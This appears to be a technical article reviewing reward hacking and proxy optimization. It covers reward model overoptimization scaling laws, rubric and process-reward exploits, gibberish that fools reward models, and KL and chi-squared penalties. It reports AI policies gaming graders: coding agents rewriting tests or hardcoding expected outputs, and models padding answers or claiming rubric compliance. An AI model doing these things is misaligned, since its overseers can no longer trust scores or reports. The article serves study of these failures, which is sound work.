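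As the paper notes, the result can be loose and doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the three-outcome example, with speed converted into minutes as before, M is 11. At β = 0.2 the KL divergence is 0.62, which limits the change in average error to 6.1 minutes. The actual change is 0.15 minutes. Most of the policy's shift is from pushing in to merging into a gap, where the proxy makes no error. The calculation uses only the width of the error range, so its limit has to cover the case where the shift goes wherever the error is greatest. The earlier results could confirm a gain for the same policy because they use the correlation, which reflects how rare large errors are under the reference policy.

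A bounded error also makes a guarantee from actions alone possible. Since the divergence between occupancy measures is at most K/(1 − γ), the average error changes by at most

M √(K / (2(1 − γ)))

In the four-state environment, the error ranges from −2 to +2, so M is 4 and the limit is 0.23, while the actual change is 0.033. The limit is consistent with the result that penalties on actions can fail, because that result concerns a penalty fixed before the environment, and here the penalty depends on both the discount factor and the size of the proxy's error. The penalty has to be strict for a long task. With γ = 0.9999, the average change in actions must be a hundred times smaller than with γ = 0.99 to keep the same limit.

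## Language models trained against reward models and graders

The limits on how much true reward a policy can lose depend on its distance from the reference policy, which here is the model before reinforcement learning. Researchers can estimate this distance well for a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every response it might write. As before, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the divergence between the two models' response distributions equals the divergence between their occupancy measures.

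The proxy is usually a reward model. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, designers often take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit them just as well.

### How training leaves the rated responses

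Before training, people compare responses that the reference model wrote, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In each training cycle, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those with above-average scores. In the first cycles, the high-scoring responses resemble the better responses that people saw, so the policy usually improves.

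Each cycle starts from the updated policy, so responses that used to be exceptional become typical, and the reference model would almost never have written the highest-scoring ones. The reward model still scores these responses, although nobody has compared any like them, and the update reinforces the overrated ones along with the good ones.

A short calculation shows how quickly optimization raises scores to levels that few or no rated responses reach. Suppose the reward model's scores for the reference model's responses follow a bell curve. The scores of the optimized policy π_β then follow the same curve, shifted up by √(2 × KL) standard deviations. At a KL divergence of 2, the average response scores 2 standard deviations above the old average, and one in 44 reference responses scores that high. At a divergence of 8, one in 32,000 reference responses reaches the new average, so a collection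 of 200,000 rated responses would contain about six. At 18, one in a billion does, and the collection would almost certainly contain none.

### A rise, a peak and a fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimized against a proxy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and used them as the proxies. The policy was usually a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters.

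Gao and colleagues optimized the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged model writes n responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This can make a response at most n times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score, measured from its starting value:

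Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Broadly, a describes the early improvement and b describes how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The policy earns less than the reference only after the curve has returned to its starting value, which is what reward hacking means here. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

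Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000, at a divergence of about 10.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold scores of policies trained against them peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and so gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's. In the traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks made the outcome worse, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes.

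They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it, so the fall must come from a different kind of noise or a breakdown in the relation between the proxy and gold scores. Their example is a reward model that has learned from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

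Their formula also suggests what fresh ratings could achieve. Suppose a designer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new responses before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is k times the gain from a distance of d/k:

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The last term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of the new ratings. They reduce only the loss from the curve's bending, since they move the rated region along with the policy. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

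### How many ratings support how much optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct alignment methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The decline can therefore occur without a separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

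Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, each response's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. The best of 2M responses exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log 2M). (The full result also accounts for the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.) A policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), the same shift as in the calculation above. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the amount of useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

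To test the dependence on data, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The largest training set had 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

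The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so for that model the data barely distinguish the two slowest-growing formulas. Under either formula, extra ratings add little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only 40% under the bare √(log M) formula. The theory also explains a plateau more directly than a fall. The limit stops rising once the comparisons contain no more information, but the true reward declines only if the proxy scores worse responses higher.

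### Higher scores for worse answers

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers may write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have another language model judge which criteria a response meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics averaging about 30 criteria, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to 1,000 separate medical questions, using rubrics written by physicians. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive to grade every training response.

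Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, on scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from a peak of 67.5%.

Rubrics repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across many prompts, so a template that satisfies one of them raises scores almost everywhere. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science experiment every one hit the length limit. The training judge's errors were also mostly false acceptances. At step 600 of the medical run, it accepted 41.5% of all criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Selection for high scores would produce this pattern, but a judge that was lenient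 from the start would produce some of it too.

Yang and colleagues then dropped a random half of each rubric at every training step, so that no template would reliably earn a reward. Late in training, the stronger judge gave average scores of 57.4% with this change and 50.4% without it on science, and 30.1% and 28.2% on medicine. This supports their explanation, but almost every setting had only one training run, and the stronger judge can also be wrong. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut in rubric training. The model increasingly claimed that its response met the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could give such responses high scores.

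A *process reward model* scores each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using only these scores as the reward. With one process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. This second policy had learned to write a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

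The second reward model looks for errors, and a solution's reward is the score of its worst step. A solution that consists of one harmless sentence and no mathematics therefore gets full marks. Solutions often begin with that sentence but rarely end there, just as cars on a ramp often stop briefly but hardly ever stay stopped. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much such training harms a capable model, because this model could solve almost none of the problems before the training.

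Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the increase in the first reward model's scores came from style. They had another language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. When they rephrased ordinary solutions and scored them with a larger version of the same reward model, the reward changed by only 0.02 on average. The two versions may differ, but the comparison suggests that style can have almost no effect on a reward model's scores for ordinary text, even when a policy can learn a style that raises them.

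Policies exploit surface features in ordinary conversation too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists response length, formatting, emojis and certain short phrases among the patterns that raise the reward without making answers better. The hacked responses in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) include padded answers and over-cautious refusals that begin with "I'm sorry". A plausible reason for the refusals is that apologies in rated data often accompany proper refusals of dangerous requests. The reward model's training data would then include both apologies and harmless questions, but rarely together.

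### Gibberish that outscores good answers

The most extreme scores come from a deliberate attack. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text for a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. Before the text was scored, a program replaced every ordinary token with another using a fixed random list, so the reward model received a jumble of word fragments, code and several languages.

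| Text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 |
| Scrambled text after training | +43.78 |

After training, all 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. None of the responses made of random tokens did, although random tokens are just as unfamiliar to a reward model. A reward model can therefore score unfamiliar text too high or too low, and it correctly gives most gibberish a low score. Training uses only the scores to find the rare patterns that the reward model overrates.

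### Measured and inferred distance

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a general mechanism in which strong optimization pushes policies into regions that the evaluator's training data covered sparsely. The experiments support different parts of this mechanism.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
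| Gao and colleagues | Gold score against KL divergence from the initial policy | That unfamiliar responses cause the fall |
| Aouad and colleagues | Peak gold score against the number of comparisons | That the proxy fails on responses unlike those compared |
| Yang and colleagues | Growing disagreement between two judges, less varied text | That the answers left the region where the training judge is reliable |
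| Tiwari and colleagues | Loss of reward after rephrasing | That the rewarded style was rare in the reward model's training data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores of optimized and random gibberish | That ordinary training would find such text |

Only the first two studies measure how the true reward changes as optimization moves the policy away from the source of the rated responses. Both use KL divergence, which is an imperfect measure of distance from those responses. A policy that begins every answer with an unusual but harmless greeting has a large divergence, although the reward model may score the rest of the answer accurately. Gao and colleagues add that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour considerably at a low divergence. Reinforcement learning also reached a far higher divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar improvement, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same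 amount of optimization in both methods.

Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Thomas Coste and colleagues that over-optimization correlates with distance from the reward model's training data.

The term "out-of-distribution" can also be misleading, because Yang and colleagues use it for test questions that did not occur in training. Here, the prompts can stay the same while the responses become unfamiliar. A rubric judge such as GPT-4o mini is a general-purpose model, so no particular set of ratings shows where it is reliable. A designer can only check its verdicts on ordinary responses, and those checks may not hold once training changes the responses.

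### Whether training still uses a KL penalty

Researchers still commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward when training language models. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as usual practice, Huang and colleagues include the penalty in their training objective, and Aouad and colleagues call a limit on divergence the consensus recipe. Gao and colleagues, however, set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments because it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. At a given divergence, the penalty did not improve the gold score, so it had the same effect on that score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. These papers describe research practice and don't establish what the leading AI companies do with their current models.

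Many training methods also restrict how far one update can move the policy from its most recent version. This makes training more stable but does not limit how far the policy can move over many updates. If each update could raise a token's probability by 20%, 38 updates in a row could raise it a thousandfold.

Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty for their attack, which limits what the result shows about training with the penalty on. Suppose a model wrote 2,048 tokens of gibberish directly, and the reference model gave each token a probability of one in 1,000. Always writing that text would mean a KL divergence of about 14,000. The gibberish scored 26 points more than the good answers, so a penalty of more than about 0.002 points per unit of divergence would outweigh that gain. Padding, templates and apologies incur a much smaller penalty because the reference model already produces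 them sometimes.

### Agents graded by tests

Coding models often train without a learned reward model. A program runs tests on their code, and the reward depends on how many pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for the true reward, which is code that does what the task asks. An agent that can edit files may rewrite a test so that any code passes. The altered test stays in place, so from then on every action looks successful.

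*The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts an experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini models. When the grader checked only whether tests passed, the models gradually learned to modify the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. A stricter grader that penalized such changes produced a policy that did not cheat.

This rise fits the mechanism if the exploit was rare before training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models hacked a standard set of programming problems before and after training on a different task. The rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models were trained first on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, so these increases don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B shows that effect more clearly, because its rate was still 3% after the example solutions and rose to 17% after reinforcement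 learning.

In training, the models overrode the program that checked their answers. On the programming problems, they used a different exploit, writing code that returned the results the visible tests expected. *Countdown-Code* interprets this as a general disposition to exploit proxies.

Only 3% of attempts contained a hack, but a designer could have noticed the hacking, since someone who reads 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one hack.

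Training finds an exploit sooner when it makes more attempts. If a hack occurs in 0.1% of attempts, a group of eight attempts at one task has a 0.8% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6% chance. In the coding experiments in *SimHack* (2026), hacking also tended to start earlier with more attempts per prompt.

Training can also reinforce exploits more strongly on harder tasks. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, compares attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight of 16 attempts pass by solving the task, each of those eight gets a value of 1. If none solves the task but one passes by exploiting the grader, that one gets 3.9. When the model can't solve a task, only exploits earn a higher reward, so the update reinforces only them.

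*SimHack* also found that training on easy tasks before hard ones led to hacking earlier than many other orders did. It offers a similar explanation: the hard tasks are then concentrated late in training, when honest successes are scarce and compete only weakly with hacks the model has already discovered. A different order substantially delayed hacking and also improved performance.

The starting frequency of hacks also depends on the prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that range from asking the model to hack whenever possible to calling hacks a sign of dangerous misalignment. Even the neutral prompt describes the hacks as ones that language models have used in training. A model that reads this may try them sooner than one that has to discover them by chance, so a frequency measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

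A change in behaviour after such training could also come from general coding practice rather than from rewarded hacks. To control for this, the researchers in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models not only on deliberately hackable tasks but also, for 50 steps, on bug-fixing tasks where a program restored the original tests before grading, so the models gained nothing by editing them.

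A model may also exploit the proxy reward often before reinforcement learning begins. In that case, training does not have to lead it into unfamiliar states for the proxy to fail.

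## When a proxy fails without unfamiliar states

If a proxy fails because of unfamiliar states, we would expect it to correlate poorly with the true reward in the trained policy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation to find out whether their proxies had failed simply because they were bad proxies. They took two versions of each policy, one from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward, and correlated the proxy and true rewards over 30 simulated runs. The correlation was lower in the later version but mostly still high, even where the true reward had fallen. The only negative correlation was the one already mentioned, for speed in the merging task.

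Highly correlated proxies did not lead to reward hacking, and the negatively correlated one led to the most. But 30 runs give only a rough estimate of each correlation. If each run contributes one pair of totals, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared the two rewards for single states and actions, and found that the correlation broke down in all five of their environments. But they had tuned the training to make hacking occur, so their result doesn't explain how a policy can do harm while the correlation stays high.

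### Correlation within a policy and between policies

Suppose policy A produces two outcomes equally often, with proxy and true rewards of (0, 0) and (2, 2). Policy B produces (10, −5) and (12, −3), also equally often. Within each policy, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 1. But moving from A to B raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 11 and lowers the average true reward from 1 to −4.

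A correlation within one policy compares its better runs with its worse ones. Reward hacking concerns the difference between two policies' average rewards, which neither correlation measures. In the epidemic simulator, for example, a policy that imposed restrictions too early in every run would still score better on both rewards in runs where the disease happened to spread slowly.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that the true reward rises as long as its covariance with the proxy is positive. To see why, suppose training gradually replaces A with B, and the difference between the two outcomes within each policy is pure luck.

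| Share of runs that follow B | Correlation | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10% | −0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50% | −0.84 | −1.50 |
| 90% | −0.61 | −3.50 |
| 99% | 0.32 | −3.95 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −4.00 |

If q is the share of B, the covariance is 1 − 50q(1 − q). The 1 comes from luck, which training can't change, just as the car couldn't change how heavy the traffic was. Only the second term, −50q(1 − q), affects training, and it is never positive. The overall covariance is negative while B's share is between about 2% and 98%. Someone who measured only at the very beginning and very end of training, which is about when Pan and colleagues measured, would miss the negative covariance.

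Their correlations therefore don't show whether unfamiliar states caused the harm. The correlation at the end of training would be the same whether B's outcomes never occur under A or occur in 1% of A's runs.

### Selection on noise

Optimizing any imperfect score also selects for its errors. Suppose the proxy and the true reward jointly follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.9, and a designer picks outcomes whose proxy reward is 3 standard deviations above the mean. The true reward of those outcomes then averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is slightly lower than their proxy reward but still very good.

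*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this disappointment in decision analysis. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, because a high estimate is partly luck. In the paper's example, which the web article *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though neither of the other options would have been better.

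Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the bell-curve example, this means multiplying the 3 by 0.9. The adjustment removes the disappointment without changing the decision, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor preserves their order.

The bell-curve example also shows that unfamiliar outcomes need not be harmful. Only about one outcome in a billion has a proxy reward 6 standard deviations above average, so no realistic record would contain one. The expected true reward of such an outcome is still 5.4 standard deviations above average, because the relation between the two rewards is the same everywhere.

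### What a fall requires

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when selecting on a noisy proxy stops helping. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, keep only outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and examine how the average true reward changes as the threshold rises.

If the error is independent of the true reward and large errors are extremely rare, as on a bell curve, the average true reward grows without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit. But the error may instead be *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If large errors are also much more common than equally large true rewards, they account for almost all of the highest scores. The average true reward then returns to its starting value, because the error is independent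 of the true reward.

Independent errors can therefore cancel all the benefit of selection, but the true reward doesn't end up below its starting value in either case. For that to happen, the errors must depend on the true reward, so that the errors that produce the highest scores go with low true rewards. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. As evidence, they used an openly available reward model to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Heavy tails are thus an unlikely cause in that reward model, although they note that OpenAI's reward models may differ.

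A proxy's error can depend on the true reward even if the proxy is unbiased. Suppose half of all outcomes are good, with a true reward of +1, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores half of these 5 points too high and the rest 5 points too low, so they score 4 or −6. The average error is zero for both good and bad outcomes, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.27. But the highest-scoring outcomes are all bad, so maximizing the proxy lowers the average true reward from 0 to −1.

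The harmful outcome in this example makes up a quarter of the reference policy's behaviour, so it is not unfamiliar. The proxy's failure in the four-state environment did not require a rare state either, since the reference policy already spent 2.5% of its time in states with stopped cars.

### Goals that the proxy leaves out

A proxy may also measure some of the designer's goals correctly but leave out the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes depend on the same limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. The proxy rises with the attributes it includes but doesn't depend on the others. A machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

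Their example is a system that recommends content and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of all four. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with made-up starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

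| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the machine gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being. After the halfway point, continuing this trade loses more value than it gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

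The minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. In the example, the loss compared with the start is only 1.86, because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. The main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine eventually pushes true reward below any given level, however low. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of true reward, the feasible states with at least that much true reward form a closed and bounded set. In other words, trading one attribute for another indefinitely must eventually push true reward below that level.

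One sufficient condition for a proxy to fail without unfamiliar states relies mainly on diminishing returns. As an attribute increases, each extra unit of resources devoted to it adds less true reward, and this gain shrinks towards zero. The machine keeps increasing the same attributes anyway, because doing so still raises the proxy.

The proof does not use a reference policy, a correlation or the frequency of any state. The recommendation proxy measures revenue and engagement correctly but omits diversity and well-being in every state, including those that occur every day.

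In practice, though, an omitted goal and an unfamiliar state often occur together. For example, a platform without any diversity would be unusual as well as bad. Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an epidemic proxy without political cost correlated with the true reward under their reference policy, but training on it lowered the true reward from −12.26 to −29.57. Either the omitted goal or unfamiliar states could explain this drop, but the two problems need different repairs, because data from unfamiliar states will not correct a formula that has no term for political cost.

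Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the world changes. In the recommendation example, the scarcest attribute gives the most true reward per unit of resources. Revenue and engagement are scarcest at the start, so they make a good proxy then. A designer who stopped the machine when all four attributes had reached 5 would keep the full 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that frequent corrections to the proxy can guarantee improvement if the machine wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for the designer to react.

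NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* after mostly positive reviews. According to the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020), however, reviewers doubted how well the results applied to current real-world settings and found the conditions hard to interpret. One especially demanding condition is that the machine must keep optimizing until the proxy is as high as it can go. Real training often stops much earlier, possibly while the true reward is still rising.

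### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. This test needs no assumptions about resources. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The proxy then rates some plans as equal when the owner wouldn't, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

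The second proxy is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen. The robot has unlimited time, so cleaning the attic doesn't prevent it from cleaning the kitchen. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, cleaning one room would leave fewer resources for cleaning the others.

Even this proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. The first policy scores 1 under the proxy and the second scores 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.8.

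Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The only exceptions are when the proxy is equivalent to the true reward or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward corresponds to a direction. Let v be the proxy's direction and u the true reward's direction, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. A step along v − u changes the proxy return by 1 − cos θ and the true return by −(1 − cos θ), so it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return whenever the directions differ. If the starting policy gives every action some probability, a short enough step leads to another permitted policy.

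Both policies visit the same states at almost the same rates, so a proxy can be hackable even when no state is unfamiliar. Considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't prevent hacking either, because some of those policies can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. With a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight cleaning plans, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward.

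The theorem doesn't imply that training will take the harmful step. If the angle is 60°, the steepest path up the proxy initially raises the true reward half as fast as the proxy. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their definition counts harmless disagreements. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes could solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward. The possibility that training will discover this isn't a concern.

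### Checking how well the reference data cover a policy

These explanations lead to different predictions about the reference policy's records. The records should already contain the harmful outcomes if the proxy fails in familiar states, but few or none if it fails in unfamiliar ones.

One measure of coverage is the *effective sample size*. It weights each recorded outcome by the ratio L, the new policy's share of that outcome divided by the reference policy's. If a few outcomes carry nearly all the weight, the record contains little useful information about the new policy. In a large record, the share of outcomes that effectively count is

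1 / (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from before. In the example with errors of 5 points, the policy that maximizes the proxy has a χ² of 3, so a quarter of the record counts. Averaging the recorded true rewards with these weights gives −1, which predicts the fall before anyone runs the new policy. In the three-outcome example at β = 1, only about 0.1% of the record counts, because it contains so few stops.

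A simpler check compares the new policy's actions with those of a policy known to behave acceptably. Pan and colleagues tried this on 74 policies, 38 of which they had labelled problematic. They measured how far each policy's action probabilities were from the trusted policy's and tested whether the problematic policies were further away. In the merging task with speed as the proxy, the average distance was larger for a problematic policy than for an acceptable one only 53% to 55% of the time, depending on the distance measure, compared with 50% for guessing. In another traffic task, the figure reached 89%. Each of the three detectors they report fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

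*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a blog post, tests coverage. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right position, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The experiment used a list of 156 words and a language model with half a billion parameters. The true score was higher for faster solutions. The proxy gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones, but it still correlated with the true score at 0.67 before training.

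Seven attempts to produce a hacking policy through reinforcement learning failed, although they used several proxies and settings. In one run, the model began to prolong its games to collect more reward, but it had stopped by the end of training. The experimenter therefore wrote a program that played for yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it. Four of the resulting policies counted as confirmed hackers because they scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true score than the model they started from. One of them solved more games than the starting model, 64.5% instead of 53%, but took more guesses.

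The reference record was 2,000 games played by a competent policy that chose a random word 15% of the time. The table shows coverage for three of the confirmed hackers and five other policies. The last column gives the share of each policy's guesses that the competent policy would almost never have made except at random.

| Policy | Effective share of the record | Guesses the reference almost never makes |
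|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the proxy, not hacking | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 1% |
| Suspected hacker, later cleared | 0.00 | 12% |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 15% |
| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 15% |

Low coverage can't distinguish hacking from improvement. Coverage collapsed for every policy the experimenter tested that was confirmed to be hacking, as the unfamiliar-states explanation predicts, but it also nearly collapsed for a policy that had become much better at the game. The weights multiply over all the guesses in a game, so many small changes can together produce a game that the reference policy would hardly ever play, even if each guess is ordinary.

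The experimenter proposes strange guesses, shown in the last column, as a second signal, since the improved policy made very few and the hackers made many. The suspected hacker that was later cleared weakens this proposal, because it made as many strange guesses as the policy that had become worse on both scores. Its true score seemed to fall at first, but two repetitions of the same training showed almost no change.

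The experimenter also compared the hacker that solved more games to a harmless policy whose weights varied about as much. None of six statistics computed from the record passed a test, chosen in advance, of whether they tracked hacking and not just distance from the reference.

The coverage results come from one random seed and one small model. All the hackers imitated the same kind of program and exploited the same proxy, so the experiment doesn't show that optimization alone would have led the model to those guesses. The experimenter didn't build a hacker that uses only ordinary guesses, and they don't know whether one is possible in this game.

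## Keeping a policy near familiar states, and what that costs

Optimizing a proxy does harm when it makes rare states that the proxy overrates common. A designer can counter this by subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The main candidates are KL and chi-squared divergence, which penalize visits to rare states very differently.

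KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of L over the new policy's visits, where L is the new policy's share of visits to a state-action pair divided by the reference policy's share. Chi-squared divergence is the average of L − 1 over the same visits. Suppose a pair receives 1% of the new policy's visits but only one in a million of the reference policy's, so L is 10,000. This pair adds 0.09 to the KL divergence and 100 to the chi-squared divergence. If the pair were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, it would add 0.16 and 100,000. A KL penalty on an exploit therefore increases little as the exploit becomes rarer under the reference policy.

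The best policies under the two penalties also differ. For a single decision with a KL penalty, L grows exponentially with the proxy reward. With a chi-squared penalty, L grows linearly with the proxy reward and is set to zero where the line would be negative. The growth is linear because the derivative of the chi-squared divergence with respect to an outcome's probability is 2L, so the marginal penalty balances the marginal gain only if L rises linearly with the reward.

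### Restraining the car in the three-outcome example

The table compares several restraints in the three-outcome example. As before, the true reward is minus the delay in minutes.

| Method | Push in | Merge into a gap | Stop for good | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | −3.01 |
| Maximize speed without limit | 0 | 0 | 100% | −12.00 |
| KL penalty, best strength | 2.9% | 96.0% | 1.1% | −2.17 |
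| Random choice from the top 10% | 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | −2.10 |
| Chi-squared penalty, theoretical strength | 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% | −2.05 |
| Worst-case training | 0 | 99.7% | 0.3% | −2.03 |
| Always merge into a gap | 0 | 100% | 0 | −2.00 |

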